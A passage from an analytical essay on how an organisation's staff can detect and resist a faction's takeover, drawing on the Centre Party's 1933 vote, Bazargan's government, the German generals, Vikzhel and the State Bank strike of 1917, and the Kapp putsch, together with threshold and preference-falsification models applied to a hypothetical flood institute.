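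Ermakoff disputes the many accounts that explain the German vote by coercion. A Nazi crowd outside the building was threatening trouble if Hitler did not get full powers, but he argues that the Social Democrats were in more danger than the Centre and that every one of them who could attend still voted no. Some of them had considered abstaining to keep open some accommodation with the regime, so they did not all think they had nothing left to lose.

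Oskar Farny, a Centre deputy, blamed miscalculation after the war, writing that in 1933 no one knew which direction Hitler would take. Ermakoff found evidence to the contrary in the party's own records. In February, the party chairman, Ludwig Kaas, warned in its bulletin of a Nazi dictatorship. A confidential memo from early March discussed the fate of the Catholic party in Fascist Italy and rumours that the Centre would be next. Ermakoff thinks that people who have given in tend to find reasons for it afterwards, and that the choice to give in produced the misjudgement.

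He also rejects a third explanation, that the Centre's deputies secretly agreed with the Nazis, because people who agree do not agonise over their vote. Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor, told his fellow Centre deputies on the morning of 23 March that the bill was "the most monstrous thing that has ever been requested from a parliament". At least three of them said they opposed it that afternoon, but the whole group then voted for it.

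In Ermakoff's account, most of the deputies were undecided and took their cue from one another. He calls this *alignment*, "the act of making oneself indistinguishable from others" (*Ruling Oneself Out*, quoted in *Non-action in times of catastrophe*, 2019). A deputy did not want to stand out, and he did not know where his colleagues stood. Kaas told the group before the vote that nobody could bear the responsibility of voting alone and that the vote "needs to be depersonalized". People can align in sequence, each following those who have already committed, or they can sound out colleagues privately or guess how everyone will react to a public event. Those who commit early can therefore lead the others in either direction, depending on how many people each person needs to see commit first.

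At Vichy, the members of parliament had an unusually clear cue. On 9 July the two chambers, voting separately, approved the principle of revising the constitution by 395 to 3 and 229 to 1. A member with doubts could see how few colleagues had so far opposed the change in public. But the lopsided votes are also consistent with coercion. The Socialist leader Léon Blum, who voted no the next day, later said that the members had been influenced by fear of fascist gangs in the streets, of French soldiers nearby and of the German army not far beyond them.

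Ermakoff's comparison with the Social Democrats shows that threats alone did not decide the vote. It is less convincing as evidence that deputies did not miscalculate. The Centre Party had churches and schools to protect, and Hitler had offered assurances about both. A deputy could believe that Hitler wanted a dictatorship and still misjudge how soon it would come, or whether he would keep his assurances. Violence probably also strengthened alignment, since people have more reason to stay with a group when standing out is dangerous.

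Both votes count as *failed* because war ended the two regimes. They also complicate the worked example. The Centre's leaders had written down evidence that belongs at stage four or five, so they were no longer waiting for proof. But each deputy had no assurance that enough of the others would vote no.

### Bazargan's government in Iran, 1979

Mehdi Bazargan, an engineer and devout Muslim, had opposed the shah for years as a leader of the Freedom Movement, a party of religious liberals. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini appointed him prime minister in early February 1979, days before the monarchy fell. The evidence about Khomeini's intentions was mixed. He had argued in lectures in 1970 that Islamic jurists should govern, but in exile near Paris in 1978 he told interviewers that he did not want to hold office himself.

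Bazargan complained to an interviewer that he held the handle of a knife while others held the blade. His government ran the ministries and, formally, the army and the police, but the Revolutionary Council, whose members Khomeini had chosen, passed the laws. Local committees with guns from looted barracks made their own arrests. Revolutionary courts began executing the shah's generals in mid-February, and Bazargan objected but could not stop them. In May Khomeini ordered the formation of the Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from the army. There was no parliament, so only Khomeini could dismiss the prime minister.

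The liberals had their best chance in June, when the government published a draft constitution with an elected president and no office for a ruling jurist. Khomeini asked for only small changes and was willing to put the draft to a referendum. Bazargan and other liberals insisted that an elected assembly debate it first, as the revolution's leaders had promised. They got a small one, the Assembly of Experts, and in August clerics won most of its 73 seats. The assembly wrote the rule of the jurist into the constitution. Nobody can know whether Khomeini would have kept to the earlier draft, but the liberals gave up a chance to adopt a constitution that favoured them because they wanted to follow the proper procedure.

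In October most of the cabinet signed a plan to dissolve the assembly for overrunning its one-month term, but Khomeini rejected it. On 4 November students seized the American embassy, three days after Bazargan met President Carter's national security adviser in Algiers. Khomeini backed the students, and Bazargan resigned. Khomeini accepted his resignation on 6 November and handed the government to the Revolutionary Council. Voters approved the new constitution in December.

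This case is also graded *failed*. Bazargan noticed the problem sooner than Papen did and offered to resign several times in nine months, but he probably never had the 80 percent chance of stage one because he owed his office to Khomeini, the man he needed to restrain. Papen's side had started with a president who could dismiss Hitler.

### The case for waiting

Insiders who act at the first sign of trouble will mostly attack people who meant no harm. Suppose that 100 groups reach stage one of the worked example and that ten of them want sole control. If those ten go through every stage, the number of harmless groups left at each stage can be calculated from the evidence column. At stage three, for instance, the ten make up 60 percent of the remaining groups, so about seven harmless groups are left.

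| Stage at which insiders challenge every group | Harmless groups attacked | Takeovers stopped, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 8 |
| 2 | 23 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first table shows that a challenge at stage three is the most likely to target a real takeover and stop it. But insiders who always acted at stage one would stop more than twice as many takeovers as those who always waited until stage three, though they would also attack 83 more harmless groups. The best time to act therefore depends on how much worse a takeover is than a wrongful attack.

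Wrongful attacks do damage. If the flood institute's staff had broken up an honest reforming group in its first year, the accounts might have stayed closed. Leaders could also turn a habit of early suspicion against any critic. The General Association of German Workers expelled Vahlteich after he merely proposed a rule change.

A failed challenge can also speed up a takeover. In an article for the *British Journal of Political Science*, John Chin and his co-authors found that dictators rapidly concentrated power in their own hands after failed coups. They argue that a failed coup gives the leader information, as well as a motive and an opportunity to move against his allies. Their evidence comes from dictatorships, but in an organisation a failed vote of no confidence would also show the leaders who opposes them.

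Svolik argues that when allies deal with a ruler in secret, they can mistake an innocent act for an attempt to seize power and start an unnecessary fight that weakens the regime. He thinks committees that meet regularly under formal rules reduce this risk and expose real attempts sooner. Insiders who get such rules early can have better evidence of a takeover while they still have a good chance of stopping it.

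In the first year, the flood institute's engineers could have asked for a rule that only a vote of the whole staff could change how the council filled its seats. An honest council would have given up very little by agreeing. The engineers would have learned more from a refusal than from two years of appointments.

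## How insiders manage or fail to act together

An organisation's staff can get stuck the way the Centre Party's deputies did in March 1933. Most may object to what the leaders are doing and be willing to act if others joined them, but they do nothing because no one wants to act alone.

### One person in a hundred

The sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced the standard model of this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must already be acting before that person will join, which is the point where the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. For example, teachers without tenure should have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

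Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot may start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in, and there is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, someone still breaks a window, but everybody else is waiting for at least two people to act, so the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

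If a share *r* of the group is acting now, the share acting at the next step, *F*(*r*), is everyone whose threshold is *r* or lower. The movement stops growing where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds lie close to the average, hardly anyone acts. As they spread out, the number of people acting rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation of the thresholds passes roughly 12.2. A survey of the staff's average willingness to act would not show this difference. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with moving the field's attention from the average to the distribution.

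Chance also affects whether a group acts. Suppose groups of 100 are drawn at random from a large population in which each of the first crowd's thresholds is equally common. In 37 percent of the groups nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody acts. In another 14 percent, one person starts but nobody has the threshold of 1 needed to follow. At most one person therefore acts in about half of the groups, so two departments with the same grievances could behave quite differently.

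### Objectors who look like supporters

In Granovetter's model, people see accurately how many others are acting. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) asked what happens when people also hide what they think. He defines a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot, and calls hiding it *preference falsification*. When many people do this, each sees many apparent supporters and becomes another one.

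Kuran's main example is the fall of the shah of Iran in January 1979. Sixteen months earlier, the CIA had concluded in a study that the country was an island of stability. As late as December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April. Kuran told the magazine Persuasion that such events would surprise nobody if people's preferences were written on their foreheads.

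In his model, people choose what to say in public by weighing their reputation against the discomfort of pretending. They leave the political outcome out of the sum, because one voice hardly affects it. Some invented numbers for the flood institute show how this produces a threshold. Suppose that an engineer can earn up to 10 points of goodwill from whichever side she publicly joins, in proportion to that side's share of the staff. If a share *S* openly opposes the council, opposing it earns her 10*S* and supporting it earns her 10(1 − *S*). Hiding her objection costs her 6 points of self-respect. She therefore speaks out when

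10*S* + 6 ≥ 10(1 − *S*),

which means when *S* is at least 20 percent, or 40 of the 200 staff. A colleague who loses only 2 points by pretending waits for 80. Somebody who loses 10 speaks first.

The model also explains why people change sides at different times. Those who privately liked the shah most stayed with him longest, some at great risk, because they would have found it hardest to pretend to prefer Khomeini.

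Kuran also observes that revolutionary governments repress even former supporters who risked their lives for the revolution. He suggests that the new leaders remember how quickly the old regime's support collapsed and fear that a small opposition would grow just as fast against them.

### Lists, ballots and pledges

Suppose 120 of the institute's 200 staff object to the rule that lets the council fill its own vacancies, and the other 80 support the council. Like the engineer, each objector will oppose the rule openly once 40 others do. The outcome depends on how the objectors try to find each other.

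| Method | What colleagues can see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of signatures | Each name as it is added | Nobody signs first |
| Secret ballot | The total | 120 to 80 against the rule |
| Pledge that binds once 41 have signed | Nothing until 41 have signed, then the names | It takes effect, and all 120 can join |

A public list of opponents that stays empty makes the council look popular. Organisers can avoid this by collecting the first 41 names privately and publishing them together. A list that starts well can grow quickly. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees signed a letter against the company's board within days.

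In a secret ballot the thresholds don't matter, because nobody can punish a vote they cannot trace. If the ballot is binding, the objectors have won. If it is only advisory, they know that 120 people object, but not whether 40 of them will act. How they learn the result then matters. When someone reads it aloud at a staff meeting, it becomes *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. An engineer in that room can expect her colleagues to draw the same conclusion she does, whereas if she got the result in a private email, she might wonder who else had read it.

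A conditional pledge addresses the fear of acting alone. Each signer promises to act only if enough others sign, and nobody sees the names until then. At the institute, the number of signatures that triggers the pledge has to be between 41 and 120. With a trigger of 30, nobody would sign, because a signer might end up with only 29 companions. A trigger of 130 would never be reached. A trigger of 60 would be safer than 41, because at 41 a single withdrawal would leave each of the remaining 40 signers with only 39 companions, and they would want to back out too.

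The person holding the names needs to be someone the objectors trust and the council cannot pressure. A leak would expose every early signer before there were enough of them to protect one another. The pledge also doesn't create objections that people don't already have. If only 35 people had minded the rule, no trigger would have worked, and an honest organiser would have learned that the staff supported the council.

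### A place to hear of a wrong

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson looks at the problem from the leader's side. A leader fighting for power needs supporters, whom Myerson calls captains, and they must fight before they are rewarded. Once the leader has won, he is tempted to withhold the reward, and no outside authority can force him to give it. If he deals with each captain separately, a captain he cheats can withdraw his own support, but the others don't find out. Captains who foresee this will be reluctant to join.

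Myerson's answer is a court or council where the leader's supporters meet regularly. A supporter can complain to the others there, and if he is absent without explanation, they know that something is wrong. If they all expect one another to stop trusting a leader who cheats any of them, the leader has a reason to keep every promise.

The strength of that reason depends on what the captains can do next. In a *weak court*, they can only refuse to help when the next rival appears. In a *strong court*, the leader falls as soon as they lose confidence in him. Myerson's numerical example has a ruler with an income of 90 per period and challengers who arrive, on average, every five periods. He and his rivals have 30 captains each, and he pays each captain 2.5, which leaves him 15. By Myerson's formula, ruling on these terms is worth 100 to him in the long run, while keeping the whole income until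 the next challenger beats him would be worth 360. Only a strong court can deter him from doing that, because he would lose everything at once. No captain would therefore have reason to join a weak court.

A rising leader therefore gains from giving his supporters a forum, but may gain from closing it once he is secure. Myerson considers tyrants such as Stalin, who set their courtiers against one another, to be exceptions whose early supporters must have misjudged them. But it is easy to misjudge a leader, as Papen did. The court Myerson describes also protects only the people its members regard as their own, so a leader can cheat anyone else without losing the members' trust.

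In *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, Carles Boix and Svolik (2013) build on the problem of secrecy in Svolik's model of power-sharing. They argue that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help a dictator's allies to watch him and hold him to his commitments, but only while the allies could credibly rebel. Anne Meng adds a stricter condition in *Accessing the State*. She argues that institutions restrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens his potential challengers and leaves him less discretion over power and resources. On either view, a monthly staff meeting would do little for the institute's engineers if the council could ignore what they agreed there.

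### Why factions cancel meetings

A faction that has won control can also make it harder for insiders to act together by limiting their contact with one another. If it cancels the general staff meeting and sees people one at a time, an engineer who has lost her post cannot tell the others why, and each of them can believe that she was a special case. When Baptist conservatives dismissed the two editors of the denomination's news service in 1990, the effect was similar, whatever their motive, because the service was one of the ways Baptists in different states heard what was happening to one another.

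Splitting up teams also works, because people pay more attention to colleagues they know. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person will act once half of a group of 100 is acting, so 48 would not normally be enough. But suppose he has 20 friends in the group, 15 of whom have joined, and he gives each friend double weight. To him, that is equivalent to 63 out of 120 people acting, or 52.5 percent, so he joins. If the leaders had moved his friends to another building, he would not have joined.

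A faction can most easily prevent resistance by removing the people who would act first. In Granovetter's original crowd, dismissing the one person with a threshold of 0 leaves 99 people who all wait for someone else. Dismissing the person with a threshold of 50 instead would still leave 50 people acting. The faction doesn't need to know anyone's threshold, because the people with the lowest ones are usually those who have already complained.

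Cancelled meetings are weak evidence on their own. New managers often find general meetings slow, and they reorganise teams for ordinary reasons. The engineers would learn more by asking for the meeting back, or by calling one themselves and seeing whether the council tries to prevent it.

### The German generals, 1933 to 1944

The German army's generals had weapons, regular contact and a common outlook. They could have removed Hitler by force, and some eventually wanted to, but at first they did not object to him. When he became chancellor, the Treaty of Versailles limited the army to 100,000 men. On 3 February 1933 he told its senior commanders that he would rebuild the armed forces. Most had wanted this for years, and a larger army also meant faster promotion. Ludwig Beck, who later led the opposition among the generals, welcomed the new government.

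German officers did not act together against the first wrongs to their colleagues. In February 1934 the defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, applied the regime's racial law to the forces and dismissed about seventy soldiers of Jewish descent. Colonel Erich von Manstein protested in writing, but the dismissals stood. During the purge that began on 30 June, SS men murdered two generals, Kurt von Schleicher and Ferdinand von Bredow. The purge also destroyed the leadership of the stormtroopers, who had hoped to replace the army, and Blomberg publicly praised Hitler for it. Everyone knew that the two generals were dead, but the officers lacked the shared expectation, on which Myerson's court depends, that an attack on one member concerns all the rest.

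On 2 August 1934, the day President Hindenburg died, Blomberg had the soldiers begin swearing an oath of unconditional obedience to Hitler by name. Soldiers under the monarchy had sworn loyalty to the Kaiser or their king, but the Weimar oaths were to the constitution, and the one introduced in December 1933 was to people and fatherland. The men swore in assembled ranks, so each heard the others do it. The oath made disobedience a matter of personal honour and probably raised many soldiers' thresholds for disobeying at once. It also gave every officer a reason to expect the others to obey, whatever any of them thought.

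In November 1937 Hitler told Blomberg and the army's commander, Werner von Fritsch, that he meant to seize Austria and Czechoslovakia. Both objected, warning him about Britain and France. Within three months both had lost their posts. Blomberg had married a woman who had a police file for pornographic photographs, and his fellow generals wanted him out. The Gestapo then accused Fritsch of homosexual acts, which were a crime. Its witness was a blackmailer whose real victim had been a retired captain called Frisch. On 4 February 1938, before Fritsch could be tried, Hitler took command of the armed forces himself, retired more than a dozen generals and transferred dozens of others.

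Hitler called the generals together the next day and presented the case against Fritsch. They had no meeting of their own where Fritsch could answer it. When General Franz Halder pressed Beck for the facts, Beck refused to discuss them and, by Halder's later account, said that a German officer's vocabulary did not include mutiny. A military court cleared Fritsch on 18 March, but he did not get his command back. German troops had marched into Austria six days earlier, and Hitler was more popular than ever. To act together, the generals would have needed a forum they controlled while the news could still have mattered.

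In the summer of 1938 Beck, by then chief of the general staff, came closest to organising a joint refusal. He argued in several memoranda that an attack on Czechoslovakia would bring in Britain and France and that Germany would lose. In July he proposed to Fritsch's successor, Walther von Brauchitsch, that the senior generals should resign together if Hitler persisted. Brauchitsch called the commanders to a meeting on 4 August, where they heard Beck's warning and nearly all agreed with it. But Brauchitsch did not deliver the speech Beck had drafted for him, which asked them to act together. Hitler soon summoned a group of younger staff officers to his house in the mountains, bypassing their commanders.

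The commanders left the meeting knowing that their colleagues shared their opinion of the war, but not whether anyone else would resign. They might have found out through a pledge that took effect only once ten of them had signed, though one leak to Hitler could have ended it. Even ten resignations might not have stopped him, since he could have promoted the officers he had just invited.

Beck resigned alone on 18 August. Hitler asked him to keep it quiet because of the international crisis. Beck agreed, and the public did not learn of it until the autumn. He had acted first, like the man who breaks the window in Granovetter's square, but hardly anyone saw him do it. Halder, his successor, then joined a plan to arrest Hitler if he ordered the attack. In Munich at the end of September, Britain and France agreed to let Hitler have the Czech borderlands. This made Beck's forecast look wrong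 and took away the occasion the plotters had been waiting for.

The plot of 20 July 1944 partly avoided the problem of thresholds. Its organisers hid their coup inside Valkyrie, an official plan for the home army to put down unrest, so that officers would carry it out as a routine order. This could work only while the officers believed that Hitler was dead, and Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb only wounded him. Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the home army, learned by telephone that Hitler had survived and refused to take part. Major Otto Ernst Remer, whose battalion was sealing off the government quarter in Berlin, changed sides after Joseph Goebbels put him on the telephone to Hitler. The radio announced Hitler's survival that evening. In Paris, the plotters had already arrested more than a thousand SS and security men, but they had to release them because Günther von Kluge, the commander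 in the west, would not act while Hitler was alive.

The grade is *failed*. Hitler's control of the army grew after each episode, and it took foreign armies to end his rule.

### Trying to use the models in advance

It is easy to describe the generals' story in terms of thresholds now that we know what everyone chose, but it would have been much harder in 1938. Granovetter concedes that thresholds are difficult to measure before people act, and that a person's threshold is specific to the situation. Halder planned Hitler's arrest in September 1938 and then helped to plan his invasions, until Hitler dismissed him in 1942.

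One can infer people's thresholds afterwards from the order in which they joined, and look for traits that early joiners share. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who had the dates on which women in 23 Korean villages took up family planning. Dozier worked out how thresholds varied with the women's characteristics in 18 villages and used the result to predict what happened in the other five. His predictions were worse than those of ordinary methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more than half. Granovetter was cautious even about the good results, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured until the women had made their choices. Insiders facing a capture rarely have data on enough earlier captures to use this method.

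Kuran's theory can explain almost any sudden collapse as the result of hidden discontent after the fact, but staff at a quiet institution may be quiet because they are content. An anonymous survey is the obvious way to find out whether they are, provided they believe it is anonymous.

The mechanisms in these models can help a faction as much as its opponents. People may also join in without wanting the result. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't want to steal cars but went along because they would have lost status with the others by holding back. Leaders can produce the same effect with an oath on a parade ground or with conditional promises. At the flood institute, each of the council's five reformers may have been reluctant to be the only one backing the rule on vacancies. If each had promised privately to vote for it provided the other four did, they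 would have had their majority before the engineers heard of the proposal.

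## Withholding work, and how leaders replace those who refuse

Staff who can act together still need some way to put pressure on the leaders. The flood institute's council could ignore a petition from 120 staff against its rule on vacancies, but it would have more trouble ignoring them if they stopped producing forecasts. How long the council could hold out would depend on how quickly it could replace them.

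### What a refusal is worth

*Leverage* is the loss insiders can impose on leaders by withdrawing their cooperation. In the simplest case, the leaders lose an amount *L* for each day of refusal and need *D* days to replace the people who refuse. Giving in would cost them *Y*. They give in if

*L* × *D* > *Y*.

*Replaceability* is how quickly and cheaply leaders can get the same work from someone else, so staff who are easy to replace have a low *D*. Suppose the institute loses £40,000 in fees for each day without forecasts, and the power to fill its own vacancies is worth £1.5 million to the council. The engineers want staff elections back, and they win if the council needs more than 37.5 days to replace them, because the lost fees would then exceed £1.5 million.

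| How the council replaces the engineers | Its total loss | Its decision |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors take over after 20 days | £0.8 million | Holds out |
| Contractors take over after 60 days | £2.4 million | Gives in |
| Contractors take over bit by bit, at an even pace, over 60 days | £1.2 million | Holds out |
| Contractors need 60 days, but the engineers work for the first 30 while the two sides talk | £1.2 million | Holds out |

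In the last row, the talks stop the losses, but the council keeps searching for contractors. The engineers would have won if they had kept withholding work during the talks.

They also need to be able to go without pay for longer than it takes the council to find replacements. If their savings last 30 days, the council loses at most £1.2 million, even if nobody can replace them. If an AI system could run the forecasts, the council could replace them almost immediately.

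The calculation includes only what the leaders lose. If the forecasts stop and a town floods, the townspeople lose most, and the engineers may be less willing to risk that than the council is. Whether the council gives in also depends on what the staff ask for. It might give up one appointment to save £200,000, but it would pay far more to keep the rule that stops anyone from removing it.

### The railwaymen's ultimatum, November 1917

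Russia had two revolutions in 1917. In March, by the modern calendar, the tsar fell and a provisional government replaced him. On 7 November the Bolsheviks, Vladimir Lenin's Marxist party, seized power in Petrograd, then the capital.

Most of the people who then withheld their work had supported the first revolution but not the second. The historian Anne O'Donnell writes in *The Bolsheviks Versus the Deep State* (2017) that state officials had greeted the tsar's fall with enthusiasm and relief. The railway union's executive (Vikzhel) had helped to defeat General Lavr Kornilov's attempted coup in September by getting railwaymen to delay his troop trains. Only two of its 40 members were Bolsheviks when the union elected it that summer, and it wanted a government of all the socialist parties. Some Bolshevik leaders came closest to being disappointed supporters. Lev Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev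 had argued against the uprising but stayed in the party, and after the uprising succeeded, they and several colleagues wanted to share power.

Vikzhel seemed to have great leverage, since Petrograd had enough grain for only a day or two and both the Bolsheviks and their opponents moved troops by rail. But the executive hesitated to use it. Delo Naroda's *Strike of State Employees* (1917), a newspaper report of 10 November, says the executive considered a strike against the Bolsheviks but gave up the idea because it would affect the food supply.

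Fighting in Moscow led the railway union, Vikzhel, to change its position. On 11 November its representative told the central executive committee of the soviets, the workers' and soldiers' councils in whose name the Bolsheviks governed, that the trains would stop at midnight unless the parties negotiated. Novaya Zhizn's *The Central Executive Committee Discusses Vikzhel's Ultimatum* (1917) reports that he also threatened the other side. If Alexander Kerensky, the deposed prime minister, fought his way back into Petrograd, he would have to surrender or the union would block every line into the city. Kamenev moved to accept the invitation to talks without further discussion, and the committee agreed. That night Vikzhel called off the strike, which had only just started, and told its strike committees to stay ready.

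Within two days the negotiators had outlined a coalition. Viktor Chernov of the Socialist Revolutionaries, the main peasant party, would lead it. The Bolsheviks would get several ministries, but Lenin and Leon Trotsky would get none. The more conservative socialists had wasted some of those two days by refusing to sit in a government with any Bolsheviks while Kerensky's troops were advancing. They softened only as he began to lose.

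By 14 November Kerensky's advance had collapsed. Lenin told the Bolshevik Central Committee that day that there was no longer any point in negotiating, and that the talks "were to serve as diplomatic cover for military operations". The remark comes from minutes printed under the wrong date in Lenin's *Meeting of the Central Committee of the R.S.D.L.P.(B.)* (1922). Lenin may have planned to use the talks this way from the start, or he may have found this use for them afterwards. He had missed the meeting that agreed to them, and Kamenev seems to have negotiated in earnest. Either way, the Bolsheviks had lost almost nothing to the strike during the three days when they were weakest.

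The committee voted to go on talking but set conditions that the other parties were bound to refuse, including seats for Lenin and Trotsky. On 15 November the Bolsheviks won Moscow. That day Lenin drafted a resolution ruling out further bargaining with the parties that had walked out of the congress of soviets. Pravda published it as *Central Committee Rejects Socialist Coalition* (1917).

Kamenev got a milder motion through the soviets' executive anyway. Lenin responded by calling in the members of the Central Committee one at a time and asking each to sign an ultimatum to the minority. Nine signed. A member alone with Lenin could not tell whether his colleagues would refuse. Roger Myerson's captains avoid this problem by meeting together.

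On 17 November five members, including Kamenev and Zinoviev, resigned from the Bolshevik Central Committee, and four people's commissars (ministers) resigned from the government. They declared that a purely Bolshevik government could survive only by political terror. Withholding their work had little effect. Yakov Sverdlov replaced Kamenev as chairman of the soviets' executive, Zinoviev returned within days, and within weeks the others were asking to come back.

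### How Lenin's side divided the union

Vikzhel could not be sure that its own members would obey a strike call. Many railwaymen supported the Bolsheviks, especially in the workshops and in Moscow. According to Rosenberg's *Russian Labor and Bolshevik Power after October* (1985), many workers at first believed that the new government would use the state's resources to rescue their workplaces. Some "nationalised" their own plants, and even major railways, expecting the state to help.

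By December the Bolsheviks had also brought the left wing of the Socialist Revolutionaries into the government. This was the part of the opposition closest to them and the strongest group in Vikzhel. A former member of Vikzhel became the commissar for railways. This fell far short of the coalition Vikzhel had demanded, but the union accepted it, probably because the elections to a constituent assembly were expected to produce a broader government soon.

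In January 1918 left-wing delegates broke away from a congress of the railway union and set up Vikzhedor as a rival to the union's executive, Vikzhel. According to a Soviet editor's note to the *Speech at a Meeting of the Council of People's Commissars*, however, the congress dismissed Vikzhel because the rank and file disapproved of it. The government dissolved Vikzhel by decree in March, so it could no longer stop the trains when workers protested that summer. Rosenberg writes that by early summer anti-Bolshevik protests were widespread among workers, and that an opposition conference of factory delegates called a general strike for 2 July.

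Kowalski, a historian of the revolution, calls Vikzhel the main protagonist in the attempt to save an all-socialist government, and considers a Bolshevik dictatorship less inevitable at that point than it looks in hindsight. Vikzhel's leverage was strong enough to support this view for about three days, while the Bolsheviks were fighting on two fronts and each day without trains could have lost them the capital. Once they had won, a strike still threatened the city's food supply but no longer their survival. Vikzhel had suspended its strike during those three days, when the threat was greatest. A real stoppage might have starved Petrograd or let Kerensky's generals take it, and Vikzhel's executive wanted neither.

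This case is graded *failed*. The Left Socialist Revolutionaries quit the government in March 1918, and by that summer the Bolsheviks had banned every other party.

### The keys to the State Bank

Tens of thousands of state officials did stop work, O'Donnell writes, locking their desks and going home, and many took keys, account numbers or decoding ciphers with them. The state had employed about 70,000 people in Petrograd before the war, and most of its offices there took part in the strike in some way. Professional unions organised the strike and paid the strikers from a fund that banks contributed to, according to the *Appendix to Chapter VII* of John Reed's eyewitness history *Ten Days That Shook the World*.

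The State Bank mattered most, because the new government had no money. V. Obolenskii-Osinskii, whom the Bolsheviks put in charge of the bank, described the takeover in *How We Got Control of the State Bank* (1918). When the government asked for ten million rubles, the bank's manager, Shipov, replied that the regulations required an order from the Treasury. The Bolsheviks then marched sailors and soldiers to the bank. The guards and junior employees had been on their side but now feared looting, so the Bolsheviks withdrew the troops to avoid a strike by the whole staff.

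They then dismissed Shipov and tried to satisfy the regulations. On 24 or 25 November Obolenskii-Osinskii brought the bank a decree ordering the transfer. Shipov's two deputies had recommended this solution the day before, but now both refused to carry it out. The next morning all but four or five of the senior officials were on strike. The accountants had come in but could not run the bank by themselves. The new managers knew banking from books, and none knew how this bank worked or even how many vaults it had.

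The Bolsheviks sent messengers to workers' organisations and hospital insurance boards to borrow bookkeepers. On the second day sailors brought in the officials who held the keys, and the Bolsheviks threatened them with arrest until they gave the keys up. On the third day the new managers opened the cash office.

They waited about three more days before taking any money. Some of the accountants supported no party and came to work because they saw the bank as a public service, like the water supply. Obolenskii-Osinskii feared that an open seizure would offend them and lead them to strike too. When he took five million rubles, the accountants grumbled until armed soldiers came in, bagged the money and carried it off. To calm them, he let them elect two accountants to go to the government's headquarters and oversee how it paid out the money.

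He was writing for a newspaper on the revolution's first anniversary and had reason to present the story as a triumph. Even so, his account shows that the bank's staff held up the money for about three weeks, and that the Bolsheviks ended the delay in less than a week once they were ready to arrest people. The Bolsheviks could not have replaced all the staff, but they needed only the keys, a few borrowed bookkeepers and the accountants who had never left.

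Elsewhere the strike lasted longer, a month or two in some offices and until mid-March among the last finance officials. O'Donnell gives several reasons why the strikers returned, starting with fear. In December the government created the Cheka, a political police force, expressly to suppress "sabotage" by government employees. Couriers and janitors, who were not part of the strike, told the Bolsheviks where their bosses lived. Then the government outlawed private transactions and took over whole branches of industry, so officials who wanted to work had no other employer.

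She argues that the strike backfired because it spurred the Bolsheviks to build their own administration and gave them a reason to create the Cheka, their political police. Officials at one Moscow bank branch later wondered whether, without the strike, the Bolsheviks would have replaced only the people at the top. That is plausible for the banks, but a party that banned its rivals within a year would probably have created a political police even if the clerks had kept working.

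### Kapp's five days in Berlin

On 13 March 1920 a naval brigade that the German government had ordered to disband marched into Berlin. Its allies, led by General Walther von Lüttwitz, declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia, to be chancellor. Army commanders refused to order their troops to fire on the brigade. The elected government fled, first to Dresden and then to Stuttgart.

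The unions and the Social Democrats called a general strike, which stopped Berlin's trains, newspapers and most of its power. Senior ministry officials refused to take Kapp's orders. When he asked the Reichsbank, the central bank, for ten million marks, its officials said nobody with authority had signed the request. Kapp reportedly told the brigade's commander, Hermann Ehrhardt, to take the money by force, and Ehrhardt answered that he was an officer, not a bank robber. Kapp gave up on 17 March and soon fled to Sweden.

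The grade is *prevented*, because Kapp held the government buildings but never controlled appointments or rules. It is hard to say how much of this the officials achieved, because they refused during a strike by millions of workers, and some of the troops and police Kapp relied on had turned against him by the fifth day.

Most of these officials had not backed the putsch, so their success isn't evidence that people who help a faction into power can later bring it down. People who did help usually face the added problem that some of their colleagues still support the faction. The comparison with Petrograd can still show when withholding work succeeds, whoever does it. Both central banks cited procedure in refusing to hand over ten million, and both sets of rebels were at first reluctant to seize it.

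Berlin's officials still had a government in Stuttgart to obey and could expect it to pay them, while Petrograd's officials had only a fund that ran out. Kapp wanted to govern through the existing ministries, so he could not govern while they stood idle. The Bolsheviks meant to do away with the old state eventually, which O'Donnell thinks made them less vulnerable to its collapse than other revolutionaries would have been. Kapp had a few thousand soldiers who could not run a railway, whereas the Bolsheviks could draw substitutes from a mass party.

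The German unions' leverage did not last. They kept the strike going for a few days after Kapp left, and won promises that the government would purge disloyal officials and give labour a say in forming the next cabinet. The government kept few of these promises once people were back at work.

### Why a ruler may want weaker staff

In November 1917 Stanislav Pestkovskii went to Bolshevik headquarters looking for a job. He mentioned to the finance commissar that he had studied finance, among other subjects, at the University of London. The commissar told him that in that case he would be director of the State Bank, as Pestkovskii recalled in *New Director of the State Bank* (1922).

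The Bolsheviks were short of candidates, but a ruler may choose less able people even when he has better ones. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a ruler picks a close assistant, a vizier, who may later get the chance to join a plot against him. An able vizier can judge which plotters are strong enough to win, so he can betray the ruler when it is safe. A less able one can't, and he knows that he will probably die if he joins a weak plotter, so he stays loyal.

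Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that 30 percent of plotters would win with the vizier's help. He gains 10 points by joining a winner and loses 20 by joining a loser. If he can't tell them apart, joining is worth

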